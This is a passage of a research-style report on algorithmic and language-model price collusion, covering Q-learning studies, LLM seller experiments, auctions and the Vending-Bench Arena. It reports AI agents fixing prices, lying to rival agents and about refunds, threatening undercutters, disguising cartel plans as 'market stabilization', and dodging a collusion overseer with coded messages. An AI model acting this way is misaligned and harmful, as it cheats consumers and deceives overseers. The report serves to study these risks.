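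Bichler and colleagues tested a wider range of algorithms in a market for identical goods. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, including each with a copy of itself. They ran each of the 28 resulting markets ten times for ten million rounds. Their price index is 0 at marginal cost and 1 at the highest permitted price.

Of the 21 markets without UCB, the method that adds a bonus to rarely tried options, 20 ended competitive. The exception, with an index of 0.46, paired PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that aims to maximize total profit over time, with an algorithm that responds to a forecast of its rival's price. Five of the seven markets with UCB also ended competitive. In the other two, the index reached 0.25 when UCB faced PPO and stayed at 0.93, close to the ceiling, when both sellers used UCB.

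The two UCB sellers had probably failed to learn. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it can't direct a punishment at a rival that has cut its price. Klein describes earlier work by Hansen, Misra and Pai that explains how UCB sellers can still keep prices high. The same prices look promising to both sellers at the same time, so their experiments move together and neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. This happens only when sales are fairly predictable, so it may be uncommon in real shops.

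PPO pursues long-run profit, as Q-learning does, but its prices still ended up competitive in five of its seven markets. Pursuing long-run profit is evidently not enough to produce high prices. However, the 2023 reply cites work by Frick in which algorithms from the same broad family as PPO learned to punish price cuts much faster than Q-learning did.

The tournament is weaker evidence about Calvano's study than its size suggests. Its seven algorithms did not include Q-learning, which Calvano's study used, and several of them are designed to minimise regret, which theory already links to low prices in some cases. The tournament does show that a result from one algorithm can't be assumed to hold for learning algorithms in general.

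### How long learning takes

Calvano's sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle with mid-range settings, and several million when they explored most. In the tournament, settling time depended on what the algorithms could observe. Some used the rival's price and the demand formula to calculate what every possible price would have earned. Two of these settled within 10,000 rounds, while markets without any such algorithms took a median of 600,000. The table converts these figures into calendar time.

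| Rounds | One price an hour | One price every five minutes | One price a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 35 days | 3 hours |
| 600,000 | 68 years | 5.7 years | 7 days |
| 850,000 | 97 years | 8.1 years | 10 days |
| 10 million | 1,141 years | 95 years | 116 days |

For a shop that changes prices every hour, most of these periods are far too long. Costs, products and competitors would change many times before the algorithms settled, and few owners would accept years of random prices. This is a problem for the reassuring results too, because buyers get little protection from a market that takes 68 years to become competitive. Klein thinks real pricing software is unlikely to rely on Q-learning alone, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is widely used in pricing.

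In Calvano's main experiment, long before the strategies settled, profits rose above the level that random exploration alone would explain. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation, where a whole run takes a few seconds of computing time.

However, what a seller learns in training may not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the collusion index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time of 850,000 rounds. If sellers set prices hourly, a tenth of that time would be almost ten years.

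In financial markets, millions of rounds can take place within days or even hours. Calvano and colleagues caution that their model would have to represent supply and demand differently for these markets, and that traders usually have less market power than shops. But they add that even a small effect on prices could be very profitable there.

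## Experiments with language-model sellers that cannot communicate

A language model can set a plausible price in its first round, without the hundreds of thousands of rounds that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language-model sellers also keep prices high. The researchers put two of these sellers in Calvano's two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

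### Two sellers and a change of wording

OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its cost, a price no customer would exceed, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and it could not send messages. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention retaliation or cooperation.

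Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions. The first told the agent to explore many strategies but added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and profits corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit was close to the monopoly level. The sentence about lower prices gave the agents no new information, since agents with either version answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more. A shop owner could easily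 write either version without expecting it to affect how hard the software competes.

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should weaken collusion, left the average price at 1.69. A newer model, GPT-5.2, averaged a price of 1.79 with the first version of the instructions, and its profits correspond to an index of about 0.43.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should have left almost no profit. On average, agents kept 0.6% of the item's value as profit when reminded that higher bids win more often, and 11.5% when reminded that lower bids mean paying less.

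### Concern about price wars

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 sellers' plans mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had it choose its price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure alone can't explain the opposite effects.

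This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, but the effect is small. Even with the less collusive instructions, the average price was 0.22 above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers responded to each other's prices. With the first version of the instructions, a seller whose rival cut its price by 10 cents tended to cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. With the second version, the cut was about 0.2 cents. They consider this consistent with sellers rewarding and punishing each other.

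But the response looks too mild to support the prices. The first estimate implies that if the rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, the seller would eventually cut its own by only about 2 cents. Two patient sellers that reacted no more strongly than that would still gain by undercutting each other until the price reached about 1.56. The sellers might react much more strongly to a large cut, but ordinary price movements can't show whether they would. Calvano's test would be more informative because it forces one seller to make a large cut.

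### Four models from four companies

Lee used the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. In the four-seller market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee tested 11 combinations of sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured results over the last 50 rounds.

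The buyers' column in the table measures consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. It is scaled to be 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' surplus | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
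| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
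| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

Claude sellers usually settled within 10 to 15 rounds on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25. In half of their runs, DeepSeek sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until they were near the competitive price, and in the other half they settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

In 16 of their 20 runs, Gemini sellers also reached profits near the monopoly level. In the other four, they stayed at 3.00, the price they had all charged in the first round. At that price, 93% of buyers buy nothing and each seller earns less than half the competitive profit. If one seller alone had cut its price to 1.80, it would have earned about 16 times as much. None did, and in their notes the sellers called the situation a stable cooperative equilibrium, but these four runs look like a failure to learn.

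The GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly gain, even though their average price was almost twice the competitive price. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where at least 86% of buyers buy nothing, so profits were low. On average, buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. According to Lee, the sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

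### Why the price leader earned less

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. During the first 30 rounds, both models adjusted their prices often and cut their own price in the next round after about half of new undercuts. After that, Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts and Claude after 18%, so the market price at that point tended to last. It was usually higher with Gemini sellers present because they started at a higher price and settled at a higher one.

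When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. At those prices, Lee's demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller 27% more customers than each Gemini seller. Each DeepSeek seller's margin is only 7% smaller, so it earns about 18% more. Matching 1.79 would have raised each Gemini seller's profit from 0.167 to 0.178, but the Gemini sellers rarely responded.

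DeepSeek earned more than Claude when the two were paired, and both earned more than Gemini. This agrees with the theory of price leadership, in which the firm that sets a high price loses customers to followers that charge slightly less. GPT sellers earned less than every partner because their drifting prices were too high just after the partner cut its price and too low just after the partner raised it. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini again earned less than both.

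When Fish and colleagues gave their two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, the seller with the more collusive wording charged more and earned less than the other. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm whose software raised the price may therefore find the one that gained least.

The weak response to undercutting also makes it harder to say why prices stayed high. The usual definition of collusion requires punishment, so sellers that let most small price cuts pass do not fit it well. The agents might still have punished a large cut, but Lee did not force any seller to make one.

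### Whether different sellers collude less

The collusion index averaged 0.31 across Lee's mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of mixing depended on which models replaced which. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, while replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowered it from 1.91 to 1.56.

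The results for individual pairs are uncertain. None remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The index for Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. The evidence is stronger for the market with all four models, where half the runs ended near the competitive outcome.

Buyers gained more from mixing models than one would expect from the profit figures. The simple average of their surplus was 0.55 in mixed markets and 0.17 in single-model ones. Most of the difference comes from markets with GPT sellers, because GPT sellers' prices tended to drift far above the monopoly level only when all four sellers were GPT. In mixed markets without GPT, the average surplus was 0.33, compared with 0.26 in the corresponding single-model markets.

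Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about differences between sellers. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, in Calvano's two-seller market. Each prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller or 0 for one meant to care only about the current round. In another test, both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. Each combination had ten runs, and a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had five.

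| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price | Rise above 1.47 | GPT-5-mini: price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 2.31 | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 2.00 | 36% |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 | 7% | 2.09 | 42% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

These results are compatible with Lee's, partly because the two studies use different benchmarks. Keppo and colleagues compare the mixed market with one in which both sellers are patient, while Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the corresponding single-model markets. By Lee's method, the benchmark for DeepSeek-R1 would be 11%, the average of 22% and 0%, which is almost the same as the mixed market's 10%. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price, but pairing different sellers had little effect of its own.

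The 10% rise may not require collusion either. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. Brown and MacKay's model gives similar prices, 1.64 and 1.54, when one seller picks its most profitable response and the other takes that into account.

Lee's sellers used different models but had the same goal and information, whereas Keppo's used the same model with different goals or information. When Keppo and colleagues paired patient sellers running a large and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the price still rose by 21%. A language model paired with a Q-learning seller did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Using different software therefore doesn't always weaken collusion, but using very different methods to choose prices may.

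The effect of unequal data is harder to interpret, because the experiment did not include a market where both sellers were unable to see each other's prices. The price may have fallen because one seller had less information, whether or not its rival had more.

GPT-5-mini's prices were also lower when the sellers differed in patience or data, but measured by profits, a difference in patience made the market more collusive. Two patient sellers charged so much that their collusion index would be only about 0.14. If one was impatient, the price fell to 2.00, close to the monopoly price, and the index would be about 0.96. Two impatient sellers charged only slightly more than cost, although a price of 1.47 would have earned them about ten times as much in a single round, so they did not follow their instructions well.

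Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the true rises are larger.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Rise | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.93 |
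| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price exactly. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds. For these, the table gives the average of the lowest final prices, which were still well above the competitive level.

### What the agent sees

The same model can also price high or competitively depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two main set-ups. In the first, which resembles Fish and colleagues' set-up, the model reads the raw record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and chooses one price every round. In the second, it reads a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns a probability to each price on a list, and a program draws prices using those probabilities until the next update. This needs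 far fewer calls to the model and costs less to run.

When two sellers offered identical goods, the first set-up kept prices high and left buyers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Under the second, prices fell almost to cost and buyers received 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products and ran each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of one price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Combining the two reduced it further, and with the complete second set-up, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Shortening the raw history did not lower prices.

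The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden. This also supports the suspicion that missing information, rather than unequal information, lowered prices in Keppo's experiment.

Hiding rivals' prices from sellers doesn't always protect buyers. In one run, a seller with the first set-up faced one that updated its probabilities every round but saw only a summary of its own results. The second seller learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The first repeatedly returned to a high price and then briefly undercut its rival to win back customers. The market price averaged about 0.26, compared with at most 0.126 under competition and a maximum of 0.36. The second seller, which could not see its rival's price, earned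 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so these figures could change a good deal if the runs were repeated.

A language model may also lead a much simpler program to high prices. In another single run, the rival followed a rule that raised its price after any sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the model charged exactly the same price as the rival. Equal prices split the customers, so the rival always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there.

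Firms may have reason to use language models even when the models don't raise prices. In 2,000-round contests with four standard learning algorithms, the second set-up earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. This advantage disappeared against better-informed algorithms. One stayed just below the first set-up's high prices and took 71% of the profit, until the language model stopped charging high prices and both sellers' prices fell.

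### Dividing products instead of fixing prices

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied another way to avoid competition. Two firms each chose how much of two products to sell in a Cournot market, where each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity sold of that product. In the main experiments, one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms used the same model and could not exchange messages.

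In the single-round equilibrium, each firm sells about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, both at a price of 63. If each firm sells only its lower-cost product, at the monopoly price of 70, it sells 60 units and its profit rises from 1,444 to 1,800. The firms do not have to agree on a price, because each is the only seller of its product.

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products in this way. Buyers' surplus fell to 73% of its level in the single-round equilibrium, compared with 67% under complete monopoly. Many of the six models tested divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

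A firm that had stopped selling a product never started again. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the agents understood re-entry would provoke retaliation. Re-entering the rival's market would earn a firm about 200 extra for one round, but if both firms then returned to competition permanently, a discount factor of 0.36 would be enough to make staying out more profitable. However, because no firm re-entered, none had to retaliate, and the agents may never have tested whether re-entry was profitable.

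The cost difference gives each firm some reason to specialise, but it does not fully explain why they did. In a run where the costs were 49 and 50, competition would have led both firms to sell similar amounts of both products, yet they still divided the products between them.

Lee cites a later study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who adapted this market to test enforcement. They found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which also suggests that giving sellers different software is not enough to prevent collusion.

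### Simple markets, small models and unreliable notes

Fish, Lee and Keppo all used Calvano's demand formula, which makes their results easier to compare but leaves them dependent on one simple market. The formula is well known, so the models may have read about it in training. Keppo and colleagues checked that their model could find the right price when they gave it the formula with different numbers, and Lin and colleagues chose their own numbers partly to avoid this problem. Fish and colleagues also raise the possibility that models learn to avoid price wars from published research and court cases on collusion.

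No experiment had more than five sellers, and most had two. The models were mostly old or small. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could reliably find the best price when it had no competitors. A model that can't do this may set high or low prices by mistake. Results from newer models are mixed. GPT-5.2 stayed below the monopoly price, while GPT-5-mini went well above it.

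The agents' explanations are weak evidence of why they chose their prices. Fish and colleagues' experiment with replaced plans shows that written notes can affect a later price, but the notes may not contain all the reasons for it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers described their situation as tacit collusion both when prices had settled well above the competitive level and when they had settled close to it.

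## Experiments with language-model sellers that can communicate

Sellers that can't exchange messages have to infer from past prices what their rivals will do. With messages, one seller can name a price for everyone to charge. This settles which price to coordinate on, a choice that repeated-game theory leaves open. Sellers can also lie to one another, promise to keep to that price, and threaten any rival that undercuts it.

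Free, non-binding messages between sellers, which game theorists call cheap talk, don't change the profit from undercutting. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a simulation in which three language-model agents ran vending machines and bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14.

Suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine and no machine runs out. If all three charge $2.15, each earns about 22 cents per customer on average. If only Sol drops to $2.14, Sol earns 64 cents per customer and the others earn nothing. If the rivals had been charging $1.60, undercutting them by a cent would have earned Sol only 9 cents. A false promise is profitable because it leads rivals to charge more, which lets the liar earn more by undercutting them.

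### Messages in a metals auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested how messages affect a market where buyers and sellers both state prices. Language models acted as all five sellers and all five buyers. Each lot of metal cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller could offer one lot and every buyer could bid for one. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the offer.

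The sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In half of the first 20 sessions, each could send one message per round to all the others. Their instructions were to maximize profit, with no suggested use for the messages.

Sellers that could message each other asked for more than $90 on average throughout, and their prices moved closer together over time. Without messages, average asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The sellers' private reasoning also contained more signs of coordination when they could communicate, according to scores from a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini. The scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the scoring, though this doesn't show that they were accurate.

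Asking for more did not make the sellers richer. The table includes later sessions in which the researchers put pressure on the sellers.

| Sessions | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (of 150 possible) | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 | about $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 | about $410 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 | about $800 |
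| Messages and pressure from a CEO | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 | about $90 |
| Messages, overseer and CEO | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 | about $110 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the other two. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives the number of trades, and each trade creates $20 for the buyer and seller to share. By this estimate, sellers that could send messages held out for higher prices and made about half as many trades. Both sides gained less, and the buyers' gain fell by more than half. However, the 95% confidence intervals for price and profit overlap between the sessions with and without messages, so the true differences could be much smaller.

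Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But when five sellers offer five lots to five buyers, supply equals demand at any price in that range. An average of $96 therefore shows that the sellers took most of the gains from trade, which they might have done without colluding. Adding a sixth seller would have made the test more informative, since competition should then have pushed the price down towards $80. The comparison between sessions with and without messages doesn't depend on the $90 benchmark.

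Sellers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered their asking prices more readily to secure a trade and coordinated less than sellers using GPT-4.1. The average trade price was $88.63 with Claude sellers, $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $89.37 with a mixture. The mixed group made the highest profit, $638, but the intervals overlap here too.

### Pressure from above

The overseer was another language model, which scored the sellers' messages for collusion each round. The sellers knew about the overseer, and their instructions warned that colluders would lose their licence to trade. If the overseer gave the highest score, sellers could send at most five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Some still tried to coordinate, with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow, but their asking prices fell and spread further apart.

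In the sessions with pressure from a CEO, the sellers received a message saying that management was scoring the average price of their trades and would decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. Prices rose by almost $6, and the overseer no longer made much difference. In round 10 of one session, when nobody had yet sold anything, a seller told the others that "seller unity continues to be our strongest tool for maximizing profits".

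Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put pleasing their boss ahead of avoiding punishment. But a seller scored on its average price has reason to refuse low-priced trades even if it ignores the other sellers. The researchers acknowledge that, even without collusion, the CEO's message may have made each seller more reluctant to lower its price. Sessions in which the sellers received the message but couldn't communicate would have helped to separate this effect from collusion.

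### Small tests with three to eight sellers

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler market. Three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 per unit. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send the other two a short message. The seller with the lowest price made the sale, and sellers tied for the lowest price shared the profit.

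The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise, or if the sale price stayed at 15 or more. They tried three versions of the instructions and ran each one five times.

| Instructions | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Rules and a goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

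These samples are too small to establish that the persona made a difference. If the second and third versions were equally likely to produce collusion, a split as uneven as 0 and 3 would occur about one time in six. A result of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true collusion rate of up to about 50%. But the four collusive runs show that high or rising prices can appear without any instruction to coordinate.

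The effect of the messages is harder to isolate because the sellers could communicate in all three versions. Huang and colleagues call the result tacit collusion and say it arises "even without explicit coordination channels", although their sellers had one. The criterion for collusion is also loose, since a small rise from a price close to cost could count. There is no monopoly price to compare with, because the profit rule sets no limit on what the buyer will pay.

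Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment with three to eight agents. Each tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

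Without direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with the same costs and identical goods would also charge the same price under competition. The margin over cost matters more, and Anthropic reports neither the prices nor the number of runs. The written agreements are therefore much stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

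Messages have a similar effect when the agents are bidding. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions with an optional chat channel. All the models tested used the channel to negotiate price floors, though nothing in their instructions suggested it.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs a longer test called Vending-Bench Arena. Agents operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. They can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the market resembles Bertrand competition in identical goods.

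Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in this market early in 2026. Its rivals ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Inc. quotes a message from Opus 4.6 telling one rival it was already coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent. Such a claim makes joining look safer, because a seller that raises its price alone will lose customers. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

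Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models, and Andon Labs found none of their other misconduct. In one run it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened sellers that cut their prices. In one message, it warned that a rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom" and asked that seller to restore the agreed prices. In the theory of repeated competition, collusion lasts only if sellers expect retaliation for undercutting, and messages let them threaten it before anyone lowers a price.

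In the five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both. The price fixing may not have been the reason, since the model also did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 in the single-player version of the test.

Because five runs are few, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations that it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more opportunities to propose a cartel, but it also wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email.

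Within a single run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing to a rival an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* reports that in another case the model refused an invitation to a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The refusal could matter a great deal in court, but it wouldn't help customers if matching kept prices just as high.

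### Why agents break agreements

In a round in July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined several price agreements and broke 11 truces across all runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on Andon Labs' post. The counts don't show which model was least reliable, because a model that joins more truces can break more of them.

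Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Agents could report misconduct to simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

With three sellers of identical goods, the threshold discount factor for keeping to an agreement is 0.67, so patient sellers should usually keep their promises. The Arena weakens that incentive. The business closes after a year, so nobody can punish a price cut at the end, and the agents' goal, according to TechRepublic, was to make more money than the other models.

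An agent that cares only about its rank gains nothing from an agreement that raises every seller's profit by the same amount. In the example with drinks at $2.15, all three sellers earn 22 cents per customer, so their ranking doesn't change. Such an agent should join an agreement only if it expects to gain more than its rivals, for instance by breaking it first. An ordinary firm would rather earn 22 cents than 5, even if its competitors also earn 22. The Arena may therefore exaggerate how often agents in a real market would break their cartels.

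Opus 5 finished the contest second to Sol despite its betrayal, according to TechFeed. Betrayal also hurt Anthropic's agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could communicate beforehand. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to how similarly agents behave when they run on the same model.

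### What betrayal does for buyers

When a seller breaks a price agreement, buyers benefit only as much as the price falls. When Sol cut its price from $2.15 to $2.14, its customers saved one cent and still paid 64 cents more than the drink had cost Sol. The cut mainly moved profit from one seller to another.

Limited stock makes the benefit to buyers even smaller. Sol had promised its rivals that everyone would sell out within a couple of days. If so, the cheapest machine runs out first and the remaining customers pay the agreed price at the other two. Sol benefits because it sells its stock sooner and can refill its machine.

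Buyers gain much more if the first cut starts a price war. But if the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time, they need more than 60 further cuts to get from $2.14 to cost, and they can agree to a new truce at any point. If the 11 truces that Opus 5 broke all came from the six Arena runs that TechRepublic mentions, it broke more than one in at least one run, which suggests that breaking one truce doesn't always stop sellers from agreeing to another.

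### Whether the agents were only playing a game

One objection to the Arena results is that the agents knew they were in a simulation. No real customer overpaid, and lying in poker doesn't make someone dishonest in business. The instructions also encouraged ruthless play by telling the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

The agents' own reasoning partly supports this objection. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 justified collusion by saying that the simulation allowed it. On another occasion it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 usually behaved well out of fear of the consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had declined on ethical grounds.

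But knowing that the market was simulated can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 never agreed to collude in the five runs where Fable 5 kept proposing it. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although simulated fraud harms nobody either. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided misconduct that was easy to detect, which was not necessarily the most harmful. A model that had decided nothing in the simulation mattered would have had little reason to distinguish between kinds of misconduct by how detectable or harmful they were.

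The objection is also weaker against the other experiments. Agrawal's sellers were told to act for a company on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Without the CEO's message, their main aim was to earn as much profit as possible, and a real firm might give its pricing agent a similar goal. The models may still have recognised that the market was artificial, since the instructions never said which metal they were selling.

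These results are good evidence that language models can propose, accept and enforce price agreements without being told to. How often they did so is not a reliable estimate for real businesses, where the prospect of real penalties or harm to real customers might deter the same models. A more direct test would put the same models in the same market twice, changing only how real the market appeared.

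## Experiments on withheld and monopolised capacity

There is much less evidence that AI agents withhold or hoard capacity than that they raise prices. Most market experiments let sellers choose only a price. COALESCE's formula rewards agents for under-declaring their capacity, but so far this has been shown only by calculation. Only a few experiments involve scarce capacity, and most of them study agents that share computers, not agents that sell to customers.

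These experiments are also easy to misread, because agents can go without capacity either when another agent hoards it or when total demand exceeds supply. A hoarder takes more than it can use and gains because others go short. In ordinary congestion, agents want the capacity for their own work and usually suffer along with everyone else when it runs out.

### A coalition in a computing queue

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three language-model agents, A, B and C, compete for one processor. Each has a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage, and a stage can't be interrupted. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. A stage can start in the cheap period only if it will also finish there. Each agent begins with $180, the price of a first stage at the cheap rate, and can't borrow. It receives $500 when it completes the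 first stage.

The queue starts in the order A, B, C. After each stage, an agent goes to the back and may move one other agent to the front. After finishing its first stage, A moved C to the front in four of six trials. It never moved B to the front, reasoning that B was next anyway. C moved A to the front in four of the six trials and B in the other two.

The table shows what happens to the cheap hours if A and C keep helping each other, if nobody changes the order, and if advancing another agent costs $80.

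| Cheap hours | A and C help each other | Plain queue order | $80 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
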